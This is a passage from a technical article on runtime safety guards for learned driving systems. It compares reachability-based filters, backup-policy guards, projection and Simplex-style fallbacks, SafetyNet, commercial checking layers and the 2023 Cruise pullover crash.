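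The calculation treats other road users as part of the disturbance, an opponent that always chooses the worst action within its limits. This guarantees that no behaviour within those limits can cause a collision if the car starts in the safe set and responds correctly. However, it can also make normal driving impossible. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver who swerves at 6 m/s² can cross the 1.7 m between two cars in 0.75 s. If the guard allows for that, very few states on the road count as safe, so engineers have to restrict the opponent to reasonable behaviour, as in RSS.

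The main practical obstacle is the size of the grid. With 31 points for each variable, a problem with four state variables has about 920,000 grid cells. A realistic car model with eight has about 850 billion, which would take more than three terabytes to store. Engineers have therefore usually calculated the safe set before driving, which takes minutes to hours for each case, and the vehicle looks up values from it on the road. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, argue that such a set becomes out of date as soon as the obstacles, the disturbances or the vehicle's behaviour differ from what engineers assumed.

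One solver for graphics processors can recalculate small problems while a robot is moving. On a workstation card, it solves a standard pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 ms and one with four in 16 ms. On an embedded computer, it solves the three-variable problem 66 times a second, using a grid of 41 points per variable. The tests were benchmark problems and a simulation of six quadcopters responding to a wildfire, and none involved a road car. Three or four variables are enough to describe the relative motion of two simple vehicles, but not sliding tyres or a junction with several road users. Fast recalculation also can't save a car that is already outside the safe set when a new obstacle comes into view.

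### Searching for one safe plan

A *predictive safety filter* avoids calculating the safe set for every state. At each time step, it searches for one safe plan from the state the car is actually in. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which describes a miniature car-like robot and its software, sets out the search as an optimisation. The filter chooses a sequence of commands whose first member is as close as possible to the learned driver's command, with a smaller penalty for abrupt changes. The sequence must satisfy three conditions:

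- each predicted state follows from the last according to the car model;
- every state and command stays within its limits;
- the last state lies in a *terminal safe set*, where a known controller can keep the car safe from then on.

If a valid plan can begin with the learned driver's command, the filter doesn't need to change that command, apart from any smoothing. Otherwise it sends the first command of the nearest plan it found and repeats the search at the next time step.

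The terminal set keeps the filter from accepting a plan that ends just before an unavoidable crash. Suppose the filter looks one second ahead and a car at 30 m/s is 30 m from a wall. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it covers 27 m in that second, so the plan contains no collision, but the car ends 3 m from the wall at 24 m/s. With a terminal condition, for example that the car must have stopped, the filter would have rejected the plan. The condition also ensures that the search has a valid plan at the next step, because the filter can take the rest of the old plan and add one command from the terminal controller. According to Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, practitioners often leave the terminal condition out because it is hard to construct and predictive control tends to work well without it. There is then no argument that the car will stay safe after the plan ends.

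In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) calculated a terminal set for a racing car on a track, then extended it in real time using predicted backup plans so that the filter would not interfere with aggressive but safe driving. The filter kept a miniature remote-controlled car within the track boundaries during aggressive manoeuvres, whether the driver was a human or a neural network trained to imitate driving.

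A track has no traffic, but on a road the filter would also need a forecast of every nearby vehicle over the whole plan, and the plan is safe only if the forecast covers what those vehicles actually do. With a realistic car model, an optimiser can also fail to find a valid plan even when one exists, so the filter has to keep the last valid plan ready.

### Testing a backup manoeuvre

The search becomes much simpler if engineers choose in advance how the car will reach safety. A *backup policy* is a fixed rule for doing this, such as braking to a stop or moving to an empty lane. The guard simulates the rule from the predicted state and checks that the car stays safe until it reaches a terminal safe set, a group of safe states where the same rule can keep it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares three guards of this type.

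*Model predictive shielding* (MPS) simulates the original driver for one update interval and the backup policy after that. If the combined path is safe, the guard accepts the driver's command. If it isn't, the backup policy takes over. The previous check had already shown that the backup policy would keep the car safe from its current state.

*Gatekeeper* uses the same simulation but tests many switching times, up to a set limit. It accepts the original command if the car could follow its driver until at least one of those times and then switch safely to the backup.

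*Backup CBF* also simulates the backup policy but does not normally execute it. The guard uses the smallest margin along the simulated backup path as its barrier function, and changes the original command as little as needed to keep this margin from shrinking too fast.

Suppose a car is driving along a clear motorway lane, and its backup policy is to move to a lane further over. Another vehicle occupies the lane between. An immediate lane change would cause a collision, so MPS and Backup CBF intervene, even though the car could safely drive straight on. Gatekeeper does not intervene, because it finds that the car can continue for a while and change lanes later. Kim, Menon and colleagues call the problem "safety evaluation on backup", because the guard's decision about a good command depends on whether an unrelated manoeuvre would work.

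They simulated this case and another in which a robot was in a narrow hallway and its only refuge from a fast obstacle was a pocket in the wall. They averaged the results over five trials.

| Filter | Original command kept, hallway | Time per step, hallway | Original command kept, motorway | Time per step, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| MPS | 55.3% | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
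| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel simulations | 87.5% | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

In the hallway, only gatekeeper let the robot reach its goal. The other two sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached.

Gatekeeper accepts every command that MPS accepts, because the switching times it tries include the single one that MPS tries. It also accepts the original command wherever Backup CBF would leave that command unchanged throughout a small surrounding region of states, but it may not do so at the region's edge. If gatekeeper predicts only a short time ahead or tries few switching times, it behaves almost the same as MPS.

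The extra freedom makes gatekeeper harder to use with learned drivers. If gatekeeper accepts a command because the backup will work in three seconds, the car may have no working backup until then, so its safety depends on following the simulated path for those three seconds. Kim and colleagues used hand-written drivers that calculate a command from the vehicle's state, which are easy to simulate. A network that steers from camera images is much harder to simulate because the guard would have to predict the images. A network that outputs a trajectory suits gatekeeper better because the guard can check the trajectory directly, but the car must then follow that trajectory and not a newer, unchecked one.

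For all three guards, engineers must design the backup policy and its terminal set offline. The guards then run their simulations online, using predicted obstacle motion. They guarantee the car's safety only if the model and predictions are correct, and a poor backup policy makes them more cautious.

### Several backups and a patch of ice

The Policy Library study by Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the model of the car's dynamics changes during a drive. A simulated car drove at 10 m/s along a three-lane road with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then reached a patch of black ice with a coefficient of 0.25. One or two obstacles stood on the ice. The guard had no information about the lower grip until the car entered the patch. Braking was a valid backup on the dry road, but on the ice the car could no longer stop in time.

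The guard has four policies: full braking, a left lane change, a right lane change, and the original driver's own behaviour. At each step, it simulates three seconds of each policy using the latest grip estimate and discards any that would fail. It then chooses the remaining policy that leaves the widest range of permitted commands, and finds the command in that range closest to the original driver's. The table shows collisions and cases where the guard found no valid command. For methods that use a single policy, the table gives the range of results across separate tests with braking, a left lane change and a right lane change.

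| Filter | Policies available | Failures in 100 trials | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | one | 73–80 | 0.2 ms |
| Gatekeeper | one | 76–82 | 1.4 ms |
| Backup CBF | one | 34–62 | 23.2 ms |
| Policy CBF (simulates one policy, without a terminal set) | one | 14–78 | 4.0 ms |
| Multiple-backup CBF | four | 0 | 493.5 ms |
| Policy library | four | 0 | 5.9 ms |

Gatekeeper did well in the April review but badly here because ice invalidated its only backup. The multiple-backup method was as safe as the library, but it took almost half a second per step, too slow for the car's controller, which updated every 0.05 s. The library ran on an ordinary laptop.

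The rule for choosing a policy mattered a great deal. When the guard instead chose whichever policy required the smallest change to the current command, it failed in 34 trials. Making only the smallest immediate correction can let the vehicle continue towards the obstacle until no good option is left.

Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be about 3 per cent. The tests capped the speed at 36 km/h, and the simulated car braked with its rear wheels only, which makes stopping harder than in a real car. The simulated grip estimate was correct as soon as the car touched the ice, whereas a real car would have to infer grip from how the tyres respond. In a separate simulation of a robot in hospital corridors, the library failed in 12 trials out of 100 and timed out in two, though the best single-policy guard succeeded in only 14. No one tested the ice scenario on a real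 car. The physical tests used a small rover among three pedestrians, with a motion-capture system supplying everyone's position, and a quadcopter among virtual obstacles.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the results might suggest. A successful simulation shows that one policy keeps the car safe for three seconds if the model is right, but not that a safe policy will exist at the next step. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues can prove lasting safety only for a library of true backup policies, each with a terminal set and a valid barrier function, and only while the car's dynamics and the obstacles' constraints stay fixed. Black ice changes the car's dynamics, so the proof doesn't cover the ice test, and the result there is experimental evidence.

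### Allowing for every legal move by other road users

The methods so far need a forecast of other traffic, and a single forecast is a poor basis for a guarantee. The group of Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich instead calculates every place that each road user could legally reach. In the framework of Pek and colleagues, the guard sits between the planner and the controller and repeats four steps:

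1. It predicts the region that each road user could occupy at each future moment.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's trajectory and adds a *fail-safe trajectory*, which brings the car to a safe state.
3. It checks that the car can't overlap with any of the predicted regions, allowing for errors in how well the car follows its path.
4. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first part. If it fails, the car carries out the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

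The prediction starts from assumed limits on how other vehicles move. They have a maximum acceleration, stop accelerating at a set speed, don't reverse in their lane, and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. If a vehicle breaks one of these limits, the guard drops that assumption for that vehicle. This lets it respond to a car on the wrong side of the road without treating every oncoming car as a threat.

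The predicted regions grow quickly. A car at 20 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere within an 8 m stretch of road after one second, and within 32 m after two. Over a long horizon, the regions would block the whole road. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the planner's trajectory and a short escape from it, using a binary search to find the latest point where the escape can begin. As the autonomous vehicle moves, new measurements reduce the uncertainty, and the next part of the plan usually becomes safe to drive.

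The length of a fail-safe trajectory is a compromise between comfort and the likelihood of passing the check. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 5 s with gentle braking at 3 m/s² and 2.5 s with hard braking at 6 m/s². The gentler stop gives other road users twice as long to move, which makes the check more likely to fail. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off. Harsh fail-safe trajectories are reasonable if the guard is expected to use them rarely.

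A short plan can still support a lasting guarantee if it ends in a state from which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff call sets of such states *invariably safe sets*. They approximate these sets from the inside, so that any error is on the cautious side, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the method to guard a driving planner built on a large language model. On motorways, for example, the plan can end by switching on a cruise controller with a proven safe following distance. SanDRA predicts what other road users will probably do so that it can interact smoothly with traffic, but for safety it relies on the full regions they could occupy.

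Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow traffic rules. RSS offers a similar guarantee, but this guard checks regions on a map and does not need a separate distance formula for each traffic situation.

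They tested the guard on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. It allowed only safe trajectories even when the planner ignored other road users, which is strong evidence that the guard does not depend on the planner's quality. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the team obtained its results in simulation. Traffic replayed from a recording can't react to the car, so these tests are little help in predicting how human drivers would cope with frequent fail-safe braking. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated an earlier version on a real vehicle in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

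In their examples, Pek and colleagues assume that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s², so the guard predicts that someone standing at the kerb will move at most 1.2 m in two seconds. A person walking at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in that time. The guard can react once it detects the person moving faster than predicted, but by then the stored fail-safe trajectory may no longer be safe.

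Pek and colleagues also claim that the car stays safe if its main computer fails, because a separate memory holds the last fail-safe trajectory. This is an advantage over a guard that must calculate its response during the emergency. To follow the stored trajectory, the car still needs a working controller, working brakes and some way to determine its position along the path.

### When a neural network learns the safe set

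A neural network can approximate the safe set of a realistic car model, which a grid can't hold. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate the Hamilton–Jacobi value of a car with eight state variables. Its inputs include the road's edges over the next 254 m, the grip, and the size of the disturbances the car must withstand. One network can therefore serve many roads and surfaces without a new calculation for each.

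At run time, the guard evaluates 129 candidate commands, including the original one. It keeps those that satisfy a barrier condition on the network's value and sends the one closest to the original. If none qualifies, it uses a recovery policy that the team trained along with the safe set.

In simulation, the guard kept the car on 11 tracks that the network had not seen in training, across friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. Without it, a deliberately aggressive driver left the track in every trial. These results assume that the guard has the correct friction coefficient. At a true coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 40 per cent of trials when the guard's estimate was 0.2 too low, and in 43 per cent when it was 0.2 too high. With an error of 0.3, it left in about 90 per cent. Underestimates caused failures because the guard's corrections did not suit a car whose tyres gripped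 better than expected. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, the car left the track in 73 per cent of trials when the estimate was 0.2 too high and in 17 per cent when it was 0.2 too low.

One remedy is to calculate the value for grip levels within 10 per cent of the estimate and use the lowest result. When the estimate was correct, this also produced no failures on the unseen tracks, and it reduced the average speed only from 13.1 to 12.7 m/s.

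Sahin and colleagues then tested the guard on a full-size electric car on a closed, dry skidpad. A professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor while driving at up to 20.8 m/s and close to the limit of grip. The guard changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and the car's centre stayed inside the corridor in every session. It also stayed inside when the guard assumed friction coefficients from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with an actual value of 0.92. The team did not test the car with the larger friction errors that caused failures in simulation. They name the graphics card in the car but do not report the computation time per step.

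This is impressive for a full-size car at its handling limit, but the guard keeps only the car's centre of gravity between the edges, so a car 1.8 m wide could have half its width outside. The tests included no other vehicles or wet roads.

Learning the safe set also weakens the safety argument. The induction holds only if every state that the guard accepts has a safe successor, so one wrong value can break it. Suppose a network overestimates the spare distance by 2 m in the braking example. At 15 m/s it would accept a state only 16.75 m from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at almost 5 m/s despite full braking. A low average error would not rule this out, so the guard has the same weakness as the learned driver it is meant to check. Sahin and colleagues therefore describe their safe set as uncertified.

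Researchers can recover some of the lost guarantees. Statistical tests on sampled states can bound how often the network is wrong, though Sahin and colleagues note that such bounds usually apply to only one fixed car model and set of constraints. Derajić builds one guarantee into the network's structure. The true value can never exceed the present margin, so he calculates the margin directly and trains the network to estimate only how much to subtract. Because that amount can't be negative, the guard never counts a position inside a known obstacle as safe, however badly the network errs. In his tests on ground and flying robots, guards of this kind avoided collisions better than purely geometric checks did.

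The structure doesn't protect against a network that subtracts too little. For the car 10 m from the wall at 15 m/s, the right correction is 18.75 m. If the network returns zero, the guard records a margin of 10 m and accepts a state from which the car can't stop. A cautious design would let the network suggest an escape but simulate it with a car model before relying on it, as the backup-based guards do. The network could then make the guard miss a way out, but the guard would still reject any escape that fails in the simulation.

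## Correcting an unsafe command or switching to a fallback

When a guard rejects a command, it usually still has to send the actuators something within a few hundredths of a second. It can *clip* each number in the command to its own limit, as Autoware's gate does. It can *project* the command by sending the closest permitted one instead. Or it can *switch*, discarding the command and handing control to a fallback. Clipping and projection keep most of the learned driver's plan, while switching keeps little or none of it, which helps if the plan itself was wrong.

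### When projection is the same as clipping

Suppose the learned driver proposes a longitudinal command *u*₀ and a steering command *s*₀. The guard allows *u* up to a limit *U*, and *s* between −*S* and *S*. Projection looks for the permitted pair that minimises

(*u* − *u*₀)² + (*s* − *s*₀)².

The first term depends only on *u* and the second only on *s*, and no limit involves both, so the guard can minimise each term separately. This gives the same result as clipping, because the best value for each is the proposal if it is within bounds and the nearest bound otherwise.

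Clipping braking and cornering separately may not satisfy a limit on their combination, such as the friction circle. If the circle's radius is 5 m/s², a demand for 4 m/s² of braking and 6 m/s² of cornering exceeds it, because the two combine to √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2 m/s². Clipping each to 5 m/s² would leave 4 and 5, which combine to about 6.4 m/s² and still exceed the limit. Projection moves the demand straight towards the centre of the circle until it reaches the edge. This multiplies both values by 5/7.2, giving about 2.8 m/s² of braking and 4.2 m/s² of cornering.

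That command respects the grip limit but may not keep the car on the road. At 20 m/s, a bend of 67 m radius requires 6 m/s² of lateral acceleration. At 4.2 m/s², the car turns too gently and drifts outwards. Braking reduces the required acceleration, but not soon enough to prevent this. The table assumes a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, a learned driver that repeats its demand, and an instant response.

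| How the guard shares out 5 m/s² | Braking | Cornering | Car's side reaches the line after | Speed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 0.85 s | 16.6 m/s |
| Projection | 2.8 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² | 1.2 s | 16.7 m/s |
| Cornering first | 0 | 5 m/s² | 1.3 s | 20 m/s |

None of these keeps the car in its lane, because 5 m/s² of lateral acceleration is enough for this bend only below about 18.3 m/s. A guard that checks a planned trajectory could have required the car to slow down before the bend, but a guard that checks only a single command would act too late.

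Which command is "closest" also depends on how the guard measures distance. If engineers make an error in cornering count four times as much as an equal error in braking, the projected command changes to about 1.8 m/s² of braking and 4.6 m/s² of cornering. This weighting makes no difference when each axis has a separate limit, but with a coupled limit it determines how much braking or cornering the car gives up, so engineers need to choose it deliberately.

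A small correction can also make a safe manoeuvre unsafe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 18 m ahead, and the learned driver swerves at 6 m/s² to move 2 m sideways. The swerve takes about 0.8 s and 16 m, so the car clears the obstacle. If a guard limits the swerve to a comfortable 3 m/s², the car has moved only 1.2 m sideways after 18 m, and it hits the obstacle at full speed because neither the learned driver nor the guard brakes. Full braking at 6 m/s² would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed to 13.6 m/s.

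### Five rules around a frozen network

The guard from August 2026 by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues shows what simple correction can achieve. They left the weights of the learned driver, TransFuser v6, unchanged and put five rules between its output and the simulated car. The guard combines throttle and brake into one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. Four rules each set an upper limit on that number, and the lowest applies:

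- The *planned-path rule* looks for obstacles within a corridor around the network's intended path. It blocks the throttle unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away, and brakes if the gap is shorter than an RSS-style safe distance. When the network's path bends around an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the guard doesn't block the overtaking manoeuvre.
- The *speed rule* reduces throttle, and if necessary brakes gently, when the car exceeds an urban speed limit.
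- The *red-light rule* brakes for the stop line, less firmly if the network is unsure that the light is red.
- The *pedestrian rule* makes the car yield early to anyone in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it.

The *steering rule* narrows the permitted steering range as speed rises, using the bicycle model, but never below a fixed minimum.

Most of the longitudinal limits come from one formula. If *v*ₛ is the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the remaining distance, and *v* is its present speed, the limit is

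(*v*ₛ − *v*)/*c*,

kept between −1 and 1, where *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the guard reacts. With 10 m left and braking of 6 m/s², *v*ₛ is about 11 m/s. At 13 m/s, with *c* at an invented 5 m/s, the limit is −0.4, so the car must apply at least 40 per cent of its braking. The formula starts to brake only once the car exceeds the speed from which it can stop, and then only in proportion to the excess. The guard therefore measures to a point somewhat before the hazard, and that buffer has to make up the difference.

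Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the correction step a projection and write it as an optimisation problem. But each rule limits only one axis, so the result is always the same as clipping each axis separately. The guard also has no limit on combined braking and steering, so it can command hard braking in the middle of a bend without checking whether the tyres can brake that hard while turning.

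They tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on Fail2Drive's 200 routes, which average 219 m and cover 17 kinds of rare hazard. They ran each route with three random seeds. They also used Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios that the network handles well. *Success* is the share of routes completed cleanly, and the *driving score* measures progress with deductions for infractions.

| Measure | Network alone | With the guard |
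|---|---|---|
| Success, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Success, Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 94.5 | 89 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
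| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a low-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, so the guard mostly replaced collisions with delays. The driving score barely reflects this because it penalises both. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reasonably argue that a benchmark shouldn't treat a cautious stop and a crash as the same kind of failure.

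The claim that the guard stays inactive when the network is right is harder to accept. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes that failed rose from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent with the guard. If ordinary driving resembled Bench2Drive, the guard would raise overall success only if unfamiliar scenes made up more than 28 per cent of routes. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard, since timeouts count as failures, like collisions, and the paper doesn't break down the Bench2Drive failures. The comparison still shows that a guard's value depends on how often the learned driver needs correcting.

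Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the blocked car in the oncoming-lane scenario from the first section as a case in which no permitted command remained. Their formulas always permit full braking, however, because no limit can fall below −1. The car had no permitted command that would make progress, and a guard that only narrows the network's choices can't generate a different route.

With coupled or two-sided limits, the permitted set can be empty. For example, one rule may require the car to steer left around an obstacle while another forbids it to cross the lane line. Projection then has no solution, so the guard needs a fallback ready to drive the car.

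### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design for switching, the *Simplex architecture*, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller that performs well but that engineers can't verify with a baseline controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller before the advanced one can put the system in a state from which the baseline could not recover.

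In a car, the learned driver would be the advanced controller, and a program that brakes the car in its lane could be the baseline. At 15 m/s, with 6 m/s² of braking, the baseline needs 18.75 m to stop before an obstacle. But if the decision module checks the gap every 0.1 s and the learned driver can accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could travel another 1.5 m and reach 15.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 19.25 m to stop, so the module has to switch to the baseline when the gap is below about 20.8 m, or earlier if the brakes respond slowly.

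The safety argument depends only on the baseline, the decision module, the switch and the assumptions behind them being correct, so it doesn't require knowing how the learned driver works. Model predictive shielding, from the previous section, follows the same pattern but uses simulation to check whether the vehicle can recover.

Projection would handle the same approach to an obstacle more gently, adding a little braking early on and leaving the steering to the learned driver. Simplex is cruder because it replaces the whole command, but the replacement comes from a controller designed to work as a unit, so it avoids half-corrected manoeuvres such as the clipped swerve. However, the baseline controller must be able to handle any scene in which it takes over.

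### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, describes a switching guard that controlled a real car in traffic. A learned driver, trained on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, planned the trajectories. Its final layer clipped quantities such as jerk, acceleration and curvature to what the car could physically do.

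A hand-written *fallback layer* then tested the whole trajectory. It rejected a trajectory that:

- exceeded limits on jerk, acceleration, curvature or steering, some of them set for comfort;
- ran a red light or stop sign, ignored right of way or left the drivable surface;
- overlapped with the predicted position of another road user, or came too close to one in distance, time headway or time to collision.

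When the layer rejected the learned driver's trajectory, it generated a set of alternatives aligned with the lane. Some kept a steady speed, some kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some made an emergency stop. The layer ran the same checks on each and, from those that passed, chose the one closest to the learned driver's trajectory. This is a switch to a fallback, but it resembles projection because it chooses the nearest option, in this case from a short list of complete plans.

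The team compared the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving not used in training.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback layer cut collisions by 95 per cent, whereas adding training data had reduced the planner's own collisions only slowly. The layer also kept events low for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data, which supports the idea that a fallback can contain an immature network's errors. Uncomfortable braking fell too, perhaps because the layer replaced jerky plans with smooth ones.

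Even so, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is one every 217 miles, which would be intolerable on a public road. The real rate might well be lower, because the simulation counted any approach within 5 cm as a collision and its other road users could change speed but not steer away.

In downtown San Francisco, the system drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers supervising. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned planner drives safely more than 90 per cent of the time. But the figure measures how often the planner's trajectories passed the checks, so it counts false interventions against the planner and overlooks unsafe trajectories that the checks missed. At the simulated collision rate, 150 miles would produce fewer than one collision on average, so the drive was too short to confirm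 that rate.

The rejected trajectories showed that the network cut corners too closely and took too little account of the size of large vehicles such as buses. The fallback layer also missed some failures. In one simulation, it permitted a trajectory that took the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback might have handled either event alone, but together they left it unable to keep a comfortable sideways distance. Simplex is meant to prevent this kind of failure by accepting a proposal only if the fallback will still work afterwards. SafetyNet instead checked whether the proposed trajectory looked safe, and its predictions of other road users were not cautious enough for this check to be enough.

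### What companies say about their checking layers

Commercial developers now advertise something similar, though the details here come mostly from the companies themselves. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent and as a "hard backstop". It says the layer uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Its two posts on the subject don't cover what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

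Waymo's 2025 post describes a single foundation model that produces objects, road features and candidate trajectories, along with signals for validating those trajectories. Even if the check uses separate logic, it may not be fully independent, because an error in the shared model could affect both the trajectories and the signals used to validate them.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that have gone further towards end-to-end driving, and points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo has evidence from its own experience, but it hasn't published a comparison of its cars with and without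 the layer.

NVIDIA describes a design closer to Simplex. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows an end-to-end model alongside a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning. The controller sits after a set of "safety guardrails" and receives either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also states that the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

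NVIDIA claims that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end system does the core driving while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* makes the same claim about the S-Class, which is meant to support Level 4 robotaxis. Both descriptions come from NVIDIA's blog, not from Mercedes-Benz. A robotaxi based on the S-Class would need the more capable fallback because it would have no driver to take over.

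### Why a fallback cannot simply stop

A driverless car usually completes a fallback by performing a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping in its lane or moving to the roadside, to reach a *minimal risk condition*, normally a stable stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, this condition need not carry the lowest available risk. SAE, the engineering body that defines the term, requires only a stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

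Stopping in the lane is the simplest fallback, but sometimes a bad one. On a motorway, a driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If a car has stopped just beyond the crest of a hill, the driver may not see it from that far away. In a city the danger is smaller, but a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine. Before October 2023, GM Cruise had attracted heavy criticism in San Francisco for cars that stopped and obstructed traffic. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have encouraged designs that move a car out of the way quickly.

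The crash on 2 October 2023 shows how that can go wrong. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath. According to a document from the CPUC, the California regulator that licenses paid rides, the car travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

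Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, explains why the car pulled over after the crash. A collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put, using factors such as the point of impact, the apparent severity and the type of road user involved. It misclassified this crash as a side impact and triggered the fallback for that kind of crash, which was to pull over. That response would have been reasonable if the classification had been correct.

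Koopman reconstructed the timing from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.41 s | The Cruise car's collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 s | It sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
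| 1.83 s | It starts the pullover |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

According to one of those reports, the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The collision checker acted too late, and the fallback made the injury worse. The system had stopped tracking her as a person before the impact, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The pullover ended early only because a wheel was slipping against her legs and the car registered a fault in its movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

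The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been much better, so the crash is not an example of a harmful stop. It shows that neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe, and that choosing between them can depend on the same perception that has just failed.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the update would have kept the car stationary. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the immediate suspension of the company's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA closed the federal investigation after the recall, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased business and none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

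### Handing control back and repeated switching

Once a fallback has safely taken over, the vehicle also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned system. The simplest rule, which SafetyNet uses, is to return control as soon as the learned system's proposal passes the checks. But the learned system may then immediately recreate the problem.

Suppose a guard requires a gap of 40 m and the learned driver keeps trying to get closer. Below 40 m the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², and above 40 m the learned driver accelerates at 1 m/s². The car can alternate between the two, its acceleration changing by 5 m/s² at each switch. This would be unpleasant for passengers and hard for the driver behind to predict. The car can also stay safe but make no progress, like the simulated robot in the previous section that kept retreating to its pocket in the hallway wall.

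Hysteresis helps here as it does with changing limits. The guard might take control when the gap falls to 40 m but return it only when the gap has exceeded 45 m and every proposal has passed for two seconds (the 45 m and two-second figures are invented). The guard must take control without delay but can usually wait before returning it. Waiting may be unsafe if the fallback can only follow its lane and the lane ends.

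The handover from the fallback back to the learned driver also has to start from what the car is doing at that moment. If the learned driver's command has changed while the fallback was driving, switching directly to it could jerk the steering. Autoware's separate transition limits address the same problem when a person hands over control. When the learned driver hands over to the fallback, SafetyNet reduces the jump by choosing the fallback trajectory closest to the rejected one.

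Gradually blending the learned driver's commands with the fallback's can be dangerous. If the learned driver plans to pass a stopped van on the left and the fallback plans to pass it on the right, the average of the two steers the car into the van. It is safer to check one complete plan that starts from the car's current position, speed and steering angle, and then switch to it.

If control keeps switching between the learned system and the fallback, the guard should probably treat the switching itself as a fault. For example, after several switches within a minute, it could keep the fallback in control, stop the car in a suitable place and request remote help.

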